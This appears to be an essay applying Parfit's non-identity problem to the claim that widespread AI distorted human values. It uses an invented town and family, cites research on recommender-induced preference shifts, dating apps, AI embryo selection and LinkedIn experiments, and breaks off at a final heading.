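# The non-identity problem for comparisons with a society without AI

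## The problem and the comparison it threatens

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about acts that affect which people come to exist. Such an act can lead to the existence of people whose lives are worse than the lives others would have had in their place. But these people would never have existed without the act, so it is hard to say that the act harmed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the problem in the 1980s, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve it.

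The non-identity problem bears on a common complaint about artificial intelligence, that it has distorted what people care about. This complaint raises the question "distorted compared with what?" One natural answer is the society that would have existed had AI not become widespread, which this report calls the no-AI world. However, the no-AI world would contain different people.

In an invented example, Mira is born in 2030 in the town of Arden. Her parents met because a recommendation system, software that selects which profiles or posts a user sees, showed them each other's profiles. An AI tutor teaches her from the age of four, and as an adult she cares little about privacy. Her grandfather Tomas, born in 1970, also lives in Arden. He cared more about privacy before he began using AI every day.

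Tomas was alive decades before AI became widespread, so he exists in both the actual world and the no-AI world. People who exist in both worlds are "common people." Mira is an "AI-dependent person" because she exists only in the actual world. In the no-AI world, her parents never meet.

### Parfit's argument

The argument starts from what Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, calls the Time-Dependence Claim: if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. Even a few seconds' delay would almost certainly have meant that a different sperm cell fertilized the egg. Some readers may think that a child from the same egg and another sperm cell could still have been you, so Parfit weakens the claim to one that hardly anyone would dispute. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of the actual date, you would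 never have existed, because the egg would have been different too.

He says only that this is in fact true, and leaves aside whether it is necessarily true. The distinction matters because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the particular person she is. On the Origin View, nobody could have grown from a different pair of cells. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an earlier version of the argument from 1983, also describes a rival view on which Plato could have had other parents, if another Greek couple had had a child sufficiently like him who wrote the *Republic*. People who hold the rival view still admit that no such thing would in fact have happened. For Mira to exist in the no-AI world, on their view, another couple there would need to have a daughter very like her, or one whose life turned out very like hers. But nobody in that world could have an AI tutor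 from the age of four, as Mira did.

Parfit then imagines a community that must either conserve certain resources or deplete them. If it chooses Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under Conservation, and then much lower for many centuries while people look for substitutes. The policy also changes the details of everyone's lives. People marry different partners, and couples who would have married anyway conceive their children at different times. A growing share of people owe their existence to the policy, and Parfit supposes that after a century or two everyone in the community does.

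The people who live in the bad centuries have lives worth living. If the community had conserved its resources, none of them would have existed. Depletion is therefore not worse for any of them, and anyone who thinks that causing someone to exist can benefit that person has to say that Depletion benefits them.

This result is awkward for the principle at the core of the person-affecting view, which many people accept before they think about such cases: "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* words it more carefully. A choice is wrong, or makes one future worse than another, only if it harms, leaves worse off or is otherwise bad for someone who exists, now or later, in the future it leads to. If Depletion does none of these things, a defender of the view has no objection to it.

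Applied to Mira, the argument runs like this:

1. Had AI not become widespread, Mira's parents would not have conceived her and she would never have existed.
2. An event harms a person only if she would have been better off without it. (This is the comparative account of harm.)
3. Mira's life is worth living, so she would not have been better off never existing.
4. So the spread of AI did not harm Mira, whatever it did to her attitude to privacy.
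5. What is bad must be bad for someone.
6. So if everyone in Arden who cares little about privacy is in Mira's position, and nobody else loses by it, nothing bad has happened there.

Step 6 depends on two conditions, and Tomas may well fail to meet both. He would have existed anyway, so it makes sense to ask whether he is worse off than he would have been without AI, and the answer could be yes. The same goes for Mira's parents if they were alive before AI became widespread. AI can have victims in the ordinary sense as long as Arden includes people who would have existed without AI, so the argument gets stronger as those people die.

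Parfit did not think Depletion was acceptable. He thought the great lowering of the quality of life must give the community some moral reason against it, so he concluded that step 5 is false. He also held that the objection is exactly as strong as it would be if the same people would exist either way. He called this the No-Difference View and supported it with a medical example.

In that example, a health service can afford only one of two programmes. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treats it. The other tests women before they conceive, for a condition with the same effect, and advises those who have it to wait two months before conceiving, until it disappears. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer handicapped children a year. If the service cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 children a year are worse off than they would have been. If it cancels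 the preconception tests, the 1,000 handicapped children born each year as a result would otherwise never have existed, and their lives are worth living. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and more of the people he knew agreed than disagreed.

Someone who shares his judgement can say, without naming a victim, that Arden has gone worse than it would have without AI. But the principle Parfit offers in support, that an outcome is worse if the people in it live less well than the people who would have existed instead, applies only when both outcomes contain the same number of people. We have no reason to expect a world without AI to have as many people as ours. Parfit knew that a wider principle was needed, called it Theory X, and did not claim to have found it. (Other philosophers resist the argument at other points, for instance by rejecting the comparative account of harm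 in step 2.) Even a better Theory X would not obviously be enough, because we can rank populations by how well their members live without learning whether Mira's indifference to privacy is a distortion.

### Which alternative the complaint has in mind

Much depends on what the critic is comparing. In one case from the 1983 paper, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would plausibly have been born if he had checked the tank, so his laziness was worse for them. In a second case, a community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living but carries risks for the distant future, and a similar catastrophe follows. These victims would never have existed without the policy, so although the deaths and injuries are similar, the choice of policy was not worse for them.

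AI offers cases of both kinds. Suppose that in 2036, when Mira is already six, the company behind her tutor adds lessons that play down the importance of privacy. A complaint about those lessons compares two ways her life could have gone, so the non-identity problem does not arise. A complaint that AI became widespread at all is more like a complaint about the energy policy, because the world without AI contains no life of Mira's to compare with her actual one. The problem therefore threatens comparisons with the no-AI world in particular, and many criticisms of AI products don't make that comparison.

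Parfit had already compared the actual world with one that lacks a technology. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. (In 1983 he mentioned railways but not motor cars, and also cited the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.) He asks this only to help readers believe that a policy could replace a whole population, and he doesn't ask how railways affected people's values, but his question applies to AI almost unchanged.

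It also shows that the argument doesn't require anyone to have made the choice. No community deliberately chose railways over a future without them, and no one has deliberately chosen AI over the no-AI world. We can still make claims about who would have existed and whether they are worse off, though a claim of wrongdoing would need an agent.

No published work seems to have applied Parfit's argument to the claim that AI distorted human values. In the blog post *is it wrong to create an ai agent*, benjaminhause asks what the identity of an AI system depends on, which is a different question. *The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024) is a closer precedent, from nuclear ethics. It extends the non-identity problem from individuals to communities and adds that the different people of a changed future would also create a different culture, with its own norms, values and languages.

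### Comparisons with life without AI in current research

Researchers do use such comparisons. In an early and explicit example, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worried that a recommender trained to keep users engaged over a long period has an incentive to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. To detect this, they needed to know how the preferences would have changed anyway. Ideally, they wrote, one would look at users who could access and process all content, rather than a small and biased selection. Such users don't exist, so the team used a recommender that shows items at random and treated this as an approximation to having no recommender. They called the preference changes that occur under the random recommender natural preference shifts.

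They tested the idea on simulated users over ten steps. A system trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted system that looked only at the next step. The team then scored the same content choices by users' natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed under the random recommender. The long-run system scored −1.09 on this measure and the short-sighted one scored 2.01. When the team retrained the long-run system with a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, its engagement score dropped to 5.28 and its score by natural preferences rose to 4.57. The results show that the method can work in a simulation, but they are little evidence of how far real recommenders shift real people. The team had deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they warned that real users'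 preferences change in more complicated ways.

What matters here is that every simulated user appears on both sides of the comparison. Later work keeps this feature and makes it easier to see. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, hold that to say an AI system influenced someone, one must first answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is relative to how the person's reward function, a mathematical stand-in for what she wants, would have developed in the absence of the system. Write $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$ for the states of mind that fix her reward function at successive times, $\pi$ for the system's way of acting, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for a policy of doing nothing. The system influences her if

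$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Both sides make sense for Tomas. If $\theta_0$ is his outlook on the day before he first used an AI system, we can ask how it would have developed from there. But if "doing nothing" means that AI never became widespread, the right-hand side has no starting point for Mira, because she would not exist in that world.

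The definition concerns one system and a person who already exists, so this is not a flaw in it. Carroll and colleagues also concede that the do-nothing policy is hard to specify in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard. However, they suggest in passing that the same model could describe the changing aggregated preferences of a collective. A collective's preferences can change because its members change, which cannot happen with one person.

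The comparison is still in use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI system may move a person's preferences from a counterfactual baseline, both in total and in any single step. Experiments with real people tend to use nearer baselines, and the two described here have no condition without AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) recruited 200 American adults. Most discussed a dilemma with a chatbot for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The shift they found in value priorities had largely disappeared by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and with a neutral one, and the follow-up lasted two weeks.

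*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how often a whole population would have used certain words if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. For each word, the method combines other words whose frequency had moved in step with it before the release, and projects the combination forward. This works only if ChatGPT did not affect how often people used those other words. The study measures vocabulary rather than values, and it covers a period so soon after the release that the speakers would have existed without ChatGPT.

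In all of this research, either the same people are on both sides of the comparison or the period is too short for births to matter, so the non-identity problem gives no reason to doubt the results. The difficulty starts when someone extends the comparison from Tomas's generation to Mira's.

### Three claims about Mira and Arden

A critic who says that AI distorted values in Arden might mean that AI made Mira worse off, that it distorted Mira's values, or that it distorted Arden's values. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need separate treatment because the non-identity problem may undermine one without undermining another.

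Parfit's argument was designed to challenge claims like "AI made Mira worse off." Steps 1 to 4 apply directly to this claim, so anyone who wants to defend it has to reject one of the premises.

Value distortion here means a change in what a person or society cares about that is objectionable because of its result or how it came about. Mira's values could be distorted even if she is content with her indifference to privacy and better off for it. If the critic means that her values differ from those she would have had in the no-AI world, he has a problem, because she would not have existed there and so would have had none. But he may mean something that doesn't depend on that comparison. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs of "value judgment distortion potential", where a user hands moral judgements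 over to the assistant. Its test is whether a person's judgements are authentic to her own values, and applying it requires no comparison with a no-AI world. It is less clear how to apply this test to someone whose own values took shape under an AI tutor.

The claim about Arden also faces a problem, even though the town exists in both worlds. Suppose Tomas and all the other common people in Arden had kept the attitudes they would have had without AI, but the AI-dependent people cared less about privacy than the people who would have lived there instead. Arden would then care less about privacy than it would have without AI, even though AI had not changed anyone's mind. A difference like this, which comes from who belongs to a society, is a membership effect.

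Parfit noticed a similar shift in meaning in ordinary talk. His example is a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby and gives him a bad start in life, although she could have waited and given a later child a better one. People tell her that waiting would be better for her child. If "her child" means whichever child she has (the *de dicto* reading), they are right. If it means the particular boy she goes on to have (the *de re* reading), they are wrong, because he would never have existed if she had waited. Parfit compares this to a general who always makes his side the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. "The people of Arden care less about privacy than they would have done without AI" can also be true in two ways. AI may have made particular people care less, or it may have changed which people exist without changing anyone's mind.

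## How AI changes who meets, who is born and who holds which role

The argument about Mira starts from the factual claim that her parents would not have conceived her if AI had not become widespread. This is easy to accept because a recommendation system introduced them. Most parents did not meet this way, so for the argument to cover Arden as a whole, AI must also have changed which children are born to couples who met at school or through friends.

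### From a changed evening to a different child

AI can change who is born because, as Parfit argued, who is conceived depends on timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither sperm nor egg cells survive for long. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this dependence on timing the "precariousness" of existence.

Suppose a recommendation system leads a woman to watch one more video than she otherwise would have, so she goes to bed two minutes later. She and her husband conceive a child that night. Because of the two-minute delay, a different sperm cell fertilizes the egg, and since each sperm cell carries a different selection of the father's genes, the couple have a different child. That child will grow up to delay, distract and perhaps marry other people, which changes later conceptions too, even if those parents have never used AI.

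Parfit's example of the miners' strike works in the same way, with television ending early instead of an extra video. He gives no source for his figure of thousands of altered conceptions, and birth statistics could not confirm it, because the number of births nine months later could have been the same as without the strike even if every baby was different.

He expected such effects to spread "like ripples in a pool" and thought it plausible that they would reach everyone within two centuries. This was a guess about an energy policy that slightly raises the standard of living. AI changes people's days much more directly than such a policy would, so there is some reason to expect its effects to spread faster.

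MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, claim that everyday acts change who is born. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly speeds up or slows down many other drivers, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds, they say, is likely to affect which of about 200 million sperm cells fertilizes the egg. They use this claim to argue that ordinary moral rules against doing harm lead to the absurd conclusion that we should do as little as possible.

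They also estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it changes 700,000 days in any way, counting one day in one person's life as one. They assume that the average person produces one child in a lifetime but don't show the rest of the calculation. The figure looks cautious, because with lifetimes of about 28,000 days, 700,000 days would contain about 25 conceptions. They concede that a single trip to the supermarket may fall short, although a small change to someone's day probably affects her later days too. An AI service with a million daily users would pass 700,000 changed days on its first day.

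Nobody has tested this directly, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since we can't repeat the same evening. The case rests on what biologists know about fertilization and on the assumption that small delays rarely cancel out exactly, both of which seem reasonable.

If MacAskill and Mogensen are right, Parfit was wrong to assume that his lazy technician's choice would not change who was born. A technician who stays to check the tank drives home later and delays different people, and over two centuries those delays can change who is born. The privacy lessons in Mira's tutor could have the same kind of effect. Mira exists with or without them, but the existence of a child conceived in Arden in 2050 might depend on them. The non-identity problem therefore arises in any comparison that covers a long enough period, not only in comparisons with the no-AI world.

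Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, denies that a different sperm cell must produce a different person. He argues that our criteria for identity across possible worlds are too vague to support such fine distinctions, and he defends a coarser account on which the same child could still have been born. Many parents might agree with him about a two-minute delay in conception. But a child from the same egg and another sperm cell would be of the other sex about half the time, and the account is even harder to apply to a child with a different mother or father. For someone who shares Wolf's view, the important question is how often AI changes who has children with whom.

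### Couples

Many couples now meet online. According to *Internet access and partnership formation in the United States*, Rosenfeld and Thomas surveyed 4,000 American adults in relationships and found that 3.9% of those who met in 1994–98 had first met online, a share that later rose to 20%. More recent American studies cited in *It takes two to tango* found that almost 40% of new heterosexual couples met online, making the internet the most common way to meet a partner. Almost a third of newlyweds met that way.

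These figures count people who met online, whether or not an algorithm matched them. They include people who got talking in a chat room or searched a website for singles in their town. Dating apps that decide which profiles to show are closer to how Mira's parents met. These apps are fairly recent. Tinder launched in September 2012 and had an estimated 50 million users by 2014, according to *Finding sexual partners online*.

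The share of couples whose meeting AI influenced could also be higher than 40%. A couple who met at a party may have gone there because they saw it advertised in a social media feed, but they would tell a survey that they met offline.

Matching software can change who is born even if its users would have found partners anyway, though it may have little effect on the number of couples. Suppose Mira's parents met through the software, and her father would otherwise have married a woman he met at work. Without the software, Mira would not exist. Surveys of how couples met can't establish whether the same two people would have found each other without it.

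### Embryos

AI can influence who is born through in vitro fertilization (IVF), even if it doesn't change the timing of conception. A clinic often has several embryos from the same couple and must choose which one to transfer to the womb. Embryologists usually grade them by eye under a microscope, but software can now score them from images taken as they grow. Each embryo comes from a different egg and sperm cell, so choosing between embryos means choosing between possible children.

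Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, tested one such system at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. They randomly assigned 1,066 women, each with at least two suitable embryos, to selection by the software or by standard grading. In the software group 46.5% became pregnant, compared with 48.2% in the standard grading group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the software was at most five percentage points worse, and the results did not rule out a larger gap. Live birth rates were 39.8% with the software and 43.5% with standard grading.

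A secondary result is more relevant to who is born. For 523 women in the software group, the team compared the embryo the software chose with the one standard grading would have chosen. The two methods agreed for 344 women and disagreed for 179. Of those 179, 44.7% became pregnant, so about 80 pregnancies began with an embryo that standard grading would not have picked.

The tool changed the choice of embryo for about a third of the women in the trial, and so changed which baby they could have. An article about the trial in The Conversation (2024) concluded that the tool "will not radically change the outcome" for a patient, because it mostly chooses the same embryo. That conclusion is fair only about her chances of having a baby.

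Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, still counts this as the only published randomized trial of deep-learning embryo selection. He also points out that when a clinic transfers frozen embryos one at a time, the software changes the order of transfer but not which embryos are available. If the patient eventually receives every viable embryo, the order can't affect how many children she has. But a couple who want one child, and have one at the first attempt, may well leave the other embryos in the freezer, in which case the order determines which child they have.

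Chance influenced which embryo was chosen before any software did. Dirican cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo in each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of them. In the other half, the choice would have depended on which embryologist was working that day.

Software has also begun to choose sperm. In one form of IVF, an embryologist injects a single sperm cell into the egg, and models can now score the candidates by shape and movement. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes a study of 102 couples in which 72% of eggs developed to a later stage with AI selection and 67% with manual selection, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether or not the software picks better sperm, it will often pick a different one than an embryologist would have. But IVF accounts for a small share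 of the world's births, so using AI to select embryos and sperm adds little to the number of AI-dependent people.

### Jobs and offices

AI can change who holds a role without changing who is born. Within a few years of AI becoming widespread, Arden might have a different mayor, head teacher or newspaper editor from the one it would have had without AI, and all of them could be common people.

The best evidence that an algorithm can change who meets and who holds which job comes from experiments LinkedIn ran in 2015 and 2019 on "People You May Know", a feature that uses machine learning to suggest new contacts. LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the feature, some suggesting more close contacts and others more distant ones. During the 2019 experiments, members made about 2 billion new connections and submitted more than 70 million job applications,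 600,000 of which led to a new job.

Because LinkedIn assigned the versions at random, differences between the groups can be attributed to the algorithm. A job counted as having come through a contact if the member joined a company at least a year after the contact was working there, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Moderately distant contacts were the most useful. The chance of getting a job through a contact rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell.

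Not all of the 600,000 jobs resulted from the algorithm, and the experiments did not show who would otherwise have been hired. But employers usually find someone to fill a vacancy, so if a suggested contact leads one person to a job, someone else probably goes without it. Software that ranks applicants for an employer could have a more direct effect, since it influences whom the employer considers.

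Changes in who holds a job also affect who is born. People who take a job in another city meet different partners there or postpone having children.

### How many people could depend on AI

LinkedIn ran its experiments years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the embryo trial finished recruiting two months before the release. The number of AI-dependent people therefore depends on when we say AI became widespread. We first use the release of ChatGPT as that date and assume that the actual world and the no-AI world were identical until then.

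Everyone conceived before then is common to both worlds, because the same sperm cells had already fertilized the same eggs. A girl conceived on 29 November 2022 might have a very different life in the no-AI world, and might die younger or older there, but she would exist. (Frozen embryos are a small exception, since a clinic could create an embryo in 2021 and transfer it in 2024 only because software ranked it first.)

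With that exception, only people conceived after the release can be AI-dependent. Their share of the population is an upper limit on the AI-dependent share, because some of them would have been conceived without AI too. This is most likely for children conceived in the first days after the release, or in places that AI had barely reached.

Children conceived after ChatGPT's release will make up about 5% of the people alive in December 2026, allowing for early deaths. The first of them were born in about August 2023. At 130 million births a year, close to the present rate, some 430 million will have been born by December 2026. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and it should reach roughly 8.3 billion by December 2026, based on the growth of about 69 million in 2026 given in Statistics Times' *World population*.

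At the same birth rate, about 3.5 billion people would have been born by 2050. If 95% of them were still alive, they would number 3.3 billion in a population of about 9.6 billion, or roughly 35%.

For 2100 it is easier to count the people conceived before the release, who will be about 77 or older. Suppose that 140 million people were born each year in the decades before 2023, that 70% of them reach 77, and that those who do live another 11 years on average. Then the number alive in 2100 is

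$$140 \text{ million} \times 0.7 \times 11 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}.$$

The United Nations expects a population of 10.2 billion in 2100, so about 89% of people would have been conceived after the release.

An earlier starting date raises all three figures. If the two worlds part in September 2012, when Tinder launched, similar assumptions give the second row:

| When the two worlds part | December 2026 | 2050 | 2100 |
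|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 5% | 35% | 89% |
| September 2012 | 21% | 48% | 97% |

The choice of date makes a large difference now and a small one by the end of the century.

Birth rates could fall faster than the United Nations expects. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), describes a UN low-birth scenario in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and shrinks to 7.0 billion by 2100. With fewer births, people conceived before ChatGPT would make up a larger share of the population, but the ceiling for the 2022 date would still be about 29% in 2050 and 84% in 2100.

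How close the true share comes to the ceiling depends on which account of identity is correct. If a difference of a few milliseconds is enough to produce a different person, nearly everyone conceived more than a few years after the release is probably AI-dependent. On Wolf's coarser account, the share could be much lower and would depend mostly on how many couples AI brought together or kept apart.

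On either view, people common to both societies will be alive for a long time. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so someone conceived just before ChatGPT's release could live into the 2140s. In 2050, when Mira is 20 and Tomas is 80, about two-thirds of the people alive will have been conceived before that release.

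## Whether AI can have harmed people who exist because of it

Anyone conceived before ChatGPT's release can ask whether AI has left them better or worse off than they would have been without it. The question is harder for Mira's generation, because many of its members would not exist without AI.

Suppose Mira's indifference to privacy leads her to give away years of health records, and at 25 she pays a high price for insurance because of what they contain. On the comparative account of harm, the spread of AI still did not harm her, because her life is worth living and she would not have existed without it.

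Suppose Tomas also gave away his records and pays the same high price. He would have kept them private in the no-AI world, so AI harmed him unless it also brought him benefits that outweigh the loss. He and Mira live in the same town and have suffered the same loss from the same cause, yet only he can say that AI harmed him.

Philosophers have different reasons for denying that Mira would have been better off never existing, as Herstein (2009) explains in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*. Some think existing is better for Mira than never existing. Others think never existing can't be better or worse for anyone, since nobody would be there to be better or worse off. The disagreement matters in practice only for people whose lives are not worth living.

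Some people claim that slavery did not harm the living descendants of slaves, because without it they would never have been born. Herstein finds this claim both wrong and offensive. Much of the work on how an event can harm people who owe their existence to it comes from the debate about reparations for slavery.

### Replies that give up the comparison

We could defend Mira's complaint by rejecting the comparative account of harm. Lukas Meyer holds that we harm people if we cause them to live below a certain level of wellbeing. We can set this level without comparing anyone's life with non-existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*. If AI had left Mira destitute, she would have a complaint on Meyer's account. But someone with a good job, friends and an expensive insurance policy is probably above the level, unless we set it very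 high.

Elizabeth Harman's account has no such level. In her view, an act harms someone if it causes her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, even if she is no worse off overall. Seana Shiffrin defends a similar idea with the example of a gold bar that someone drops from the sky as a gift. If it hits you on the head, it harms you, even if you would gladly take the injury in exchange for the gold. Mira's indifference to privacy isn't on Harman's list, but the distress it later causes Mira might be.

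It is hard to distinguish a surgeon from an attacker on non-comparative accounts of harm, since both may cut open someone's chest. Gardner (2014) agrees with critics that the non-comparative account is inadequate, but thinks other harm-based replies to the non-identity problem may survive.

James Woodward appeals to rights instead. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his right not to face racial discrimination. Mira could similarly argue that, even if she would not have existed otherwise, she had a right to a better upbringing than one that never gave her a chance to think about privacy for herself.

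The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to replies of this kind. Parfit doubted that an act can violate someone's right in any way that matters if she doesn't regret it. We might treat Mira as having waived the right in advance, as a surgeon does with an unconscious patient who needs an operation. The appeal to rights may also imply that too many acts are wrong. If every child has a right not to be born a slave, an enslaved couple who cannot escape, and whose children would all be slaves, would violate that right by having a child, but it seems harsh to say that they would act wrongly. Parents would be in a similar position if every town used AI tutors and children had a right to grow up without them.

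David Heyd's position rules out the appeal to rights at an earlier stage. He holds that until we create someone, we can decide not to give her any moral status, so she has no rights that the decision to create her could violate. This would rule out a complaint by Mira about the events that led to her existence, but not one about how her tutor treated her.

Parfit's impersonal principle lets us say that Arden has gone worse without naming a victim. He later proposed a version that counts existence as a benefit. On this version, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Mira could accept either principle and regret what happened to Arden, but neither gives her a grievance of her own.

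### Whether Mira could have been better off

Melinda Roberts revises the comparative account by replacing how well off someone *would* have been with how well off that person *could* have been, given what people were able to do at the time. She makes this argument in a chapter of Roberts and Wasserman's collection *Harming Future Persons* (2009). An earlier version, about Parfit's Depletion case, appears in *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007).

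Her main example comes from Gregory Kavka. A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. The couple sign the contract and have a child whose life is worth living despite the slavery. If they had refused, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment, and this child would never have existed. So signing the contract seems not to have been worse for the child.

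Roberts replies that the couple could have refused the contract and still conceived at exactly the same moment and in the same way. They could have spent the six seconds it took to sign only pretending to sign. No law of nature prevented this, and the same child would then have been born free.

An obvious response is that this was fantastically unlikely. Roberts agrees, but points out that before the couple acted, it was just as unlikely that this particular child would exist if they signed. Her illustrative numbers put the child's wellbeing at 100 as a slave and 200 if free, and the chance that this child would exist if the couple refused at one in ten billion. If we use the same chance for signing, the expected value of each choice for the child is:

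$$\text{refusing: } 10^{-10} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

$$\text{signing: } 10^{-10} \times 100 = 10^{-8}$$

Refusing is twice as good for the child. It looks worse only if we compare the tiny expected value of refusing with the 100 that the child actually gets after the couple sign. Roberts says many non-identity cases rest on this mistake of using what we learned afterwards to evaluate one choice but not the other. She adds that a lower expected value is only a risk to the child, and the couple harm the child because that risk comes true.

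Roberts's argument doesn't cover every case. Until doctors can correct the gene for Huntington's disease in an embryo, a child with that gene could not have existed without it. Roberts accepts that the parents' choice to have this child may harm nobody, and says it is also less clear in such cases that the parents did anything wrong. If software selects an embryo with an untreatable genetic condition, the child it grows into is in the same position. Mira's case is different because the egg and sperm cell she grew from did not determine who would teach her.

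Suppose that in 2028, two years before Mira's birth, Arden's council chose the AI tutor that would later teach her, although a better one was available. If it had chosen the better tutor, the meeting would have ended earlier, people would have driven home at different times, and Mira's parents would eventually have conceived a different child. On the comparative account, choosing the worse tutor did not harm Mira. Roberts could answer that the council could have chosen the better tutor in a meeting of the same length, and Mira would then have existed and kept her records private. The council had no idea which children its decision would lead to, so her chances of existing were equally small whichever tutor it chose.

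It is harder to extend this to AI as a whole. Write $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_0$ for Mira's chances of existing with and without widespread AI, and $w_{\text{AI}}$ and $w_0$ for how well her life would go in each case. The no-AI world has the higher expected value for her only if

$$p_0 \, w_0 > p_{\text{AI}} \, w_{\text{AI}}.$$

If Mira's life would have been 10% better without AI, then $p_0$ has to be more than about 91% of $p_{\text{AI}}$. Whether it is depends on when we calculate the two probabilities. In 2022 nobody had any reason to think that AI would favour Mira's parents over other possible couples, so her chances of existing were about as tiny with AI as without it. But just before the recommendation system showed her parents each other's profiles, an engineer who could see its data would have known that switching it off would make Mira much less likely to exist.

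A further problem is that Roberts compares alternatives that were open to an agent. The council could have picked another tutor, but no single person, company or government could have chosen the no-AI world. Perhaps many of them together could have.

Greene, one of the critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the harm Roberts finds in Depletion is many orders of magnitude too small to explain why Depletion seems so wrong. In Kavka's case, for example, refusing the contract improves the child's prospects by only one hundred-millionth of a point. Roberts could reply that the harm is the full 100 points that the child misses out on.

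To me, a bigger problem is how much Roberts counts as harm. In her sense, people harm Mira whenever they could have given her a better life and didn't. For example, a tutor slightly worse than the best one available harms her. Roberts doesn't have to call every such choice wrong, because she treats harm as necessary but not sufficient for wrongdoing. But "AI harmed Mira" becomes a much weaker accusation if almost everyone who influenced her life harmed her too.

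### Failures after Mira's birth

Bernard Boxill and George Sher look for a wrong that occurs when the person already exists. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, describes their shared argument. People who commit an injustice owe their victims reparation, and failing to provide it is a further wrong. Boxill and Sher accept that the victims' descendants might never have existed without the original injustice, but the failure to provide reparation can continue after those descendants are born.

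Suppose a former slaveholder owes a woman compensation in 1866 and still has not paid when her daughter is two. If he paid now, the same girl would grow up less poor, so by not paying he harms her and comes to owe her something too. If she later has a son and is still unpaid, her son can be harmed in the same way. A chain of such failures could reach the present without anyone having to compare a life with non-existence. Payment before a child's conception would probably have led to a different child, so each child can complain only about failures to pay after their own conception.

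Suppose that in 2026 an AI company tricks Mira's future parents into giving up their health records and persuades them that it doesn't matter who has the records. The company owes them an honest account of what it did. If it tells them in 2032, when Mira is two, they teach her to be careful with her own records. If it says nothing, she later gives hers away. Mira exists in both cases, so the company's silence can harm her.

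Cohen regards the argument as incomplete. The company owes the explanation to Mira's parents, and failing to give someone what they are owed doesn't usually wrong everyone else who would have benefited. Mira needs a claim of her own, which might come from her parents' duty to prepare her for adult life, if the company's silence prevents them from fulfilling it.

Herstein (2008), in *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem*, raises several further objections, including that some harms skip generations. If Arden throws out its archive of writing from before AI and nobody misses it until 2080, the people alive in between have lost nothing. Nobody owes them anything, so no chain of unpaid debts connects people in 2080 with the original decision.

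Herstein also thinks the argument supports compensation for the wrong reasons. Descendants of slaves say that slavery harmed them, but on this view a later failure to pay harmed them. Similarly, the critic wanted to say that manipulation by AI in 2026 harmed Mira, but ends up saying that silence in 2032 did. Herstein adds that the argument can't distinguish descendants from other people who would have gained from the payment. If Mira's father would have invested his compensation in a friend's restaurant, the friend seems to have as good a claim as Mira. Herstein's own proposal relies on harm to groups.

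*On Compensation and Return* (2011), which criticises Sher's argument, distinguishes compensating people from returning what they lost. The distinction matters for values as well as property. Arden could try to restore Tomas's old concern for privacy, but Mira never had that concern, so Arden cannot restore it to her.

The argument also needs an original wrong. If AI spread through millions of reasonable decisions, perhaps nobody owes reparation for it, and the chain never starts. A critic could still say that Arden has a duty to educate its children well, and that it failed Mira in 2036 by letting the company add lessons that play down privacy. That complaint seems good, but it is about her schooling, and it would be just as strong if a human teacher had given the lessons.

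### Growing up somewhere else

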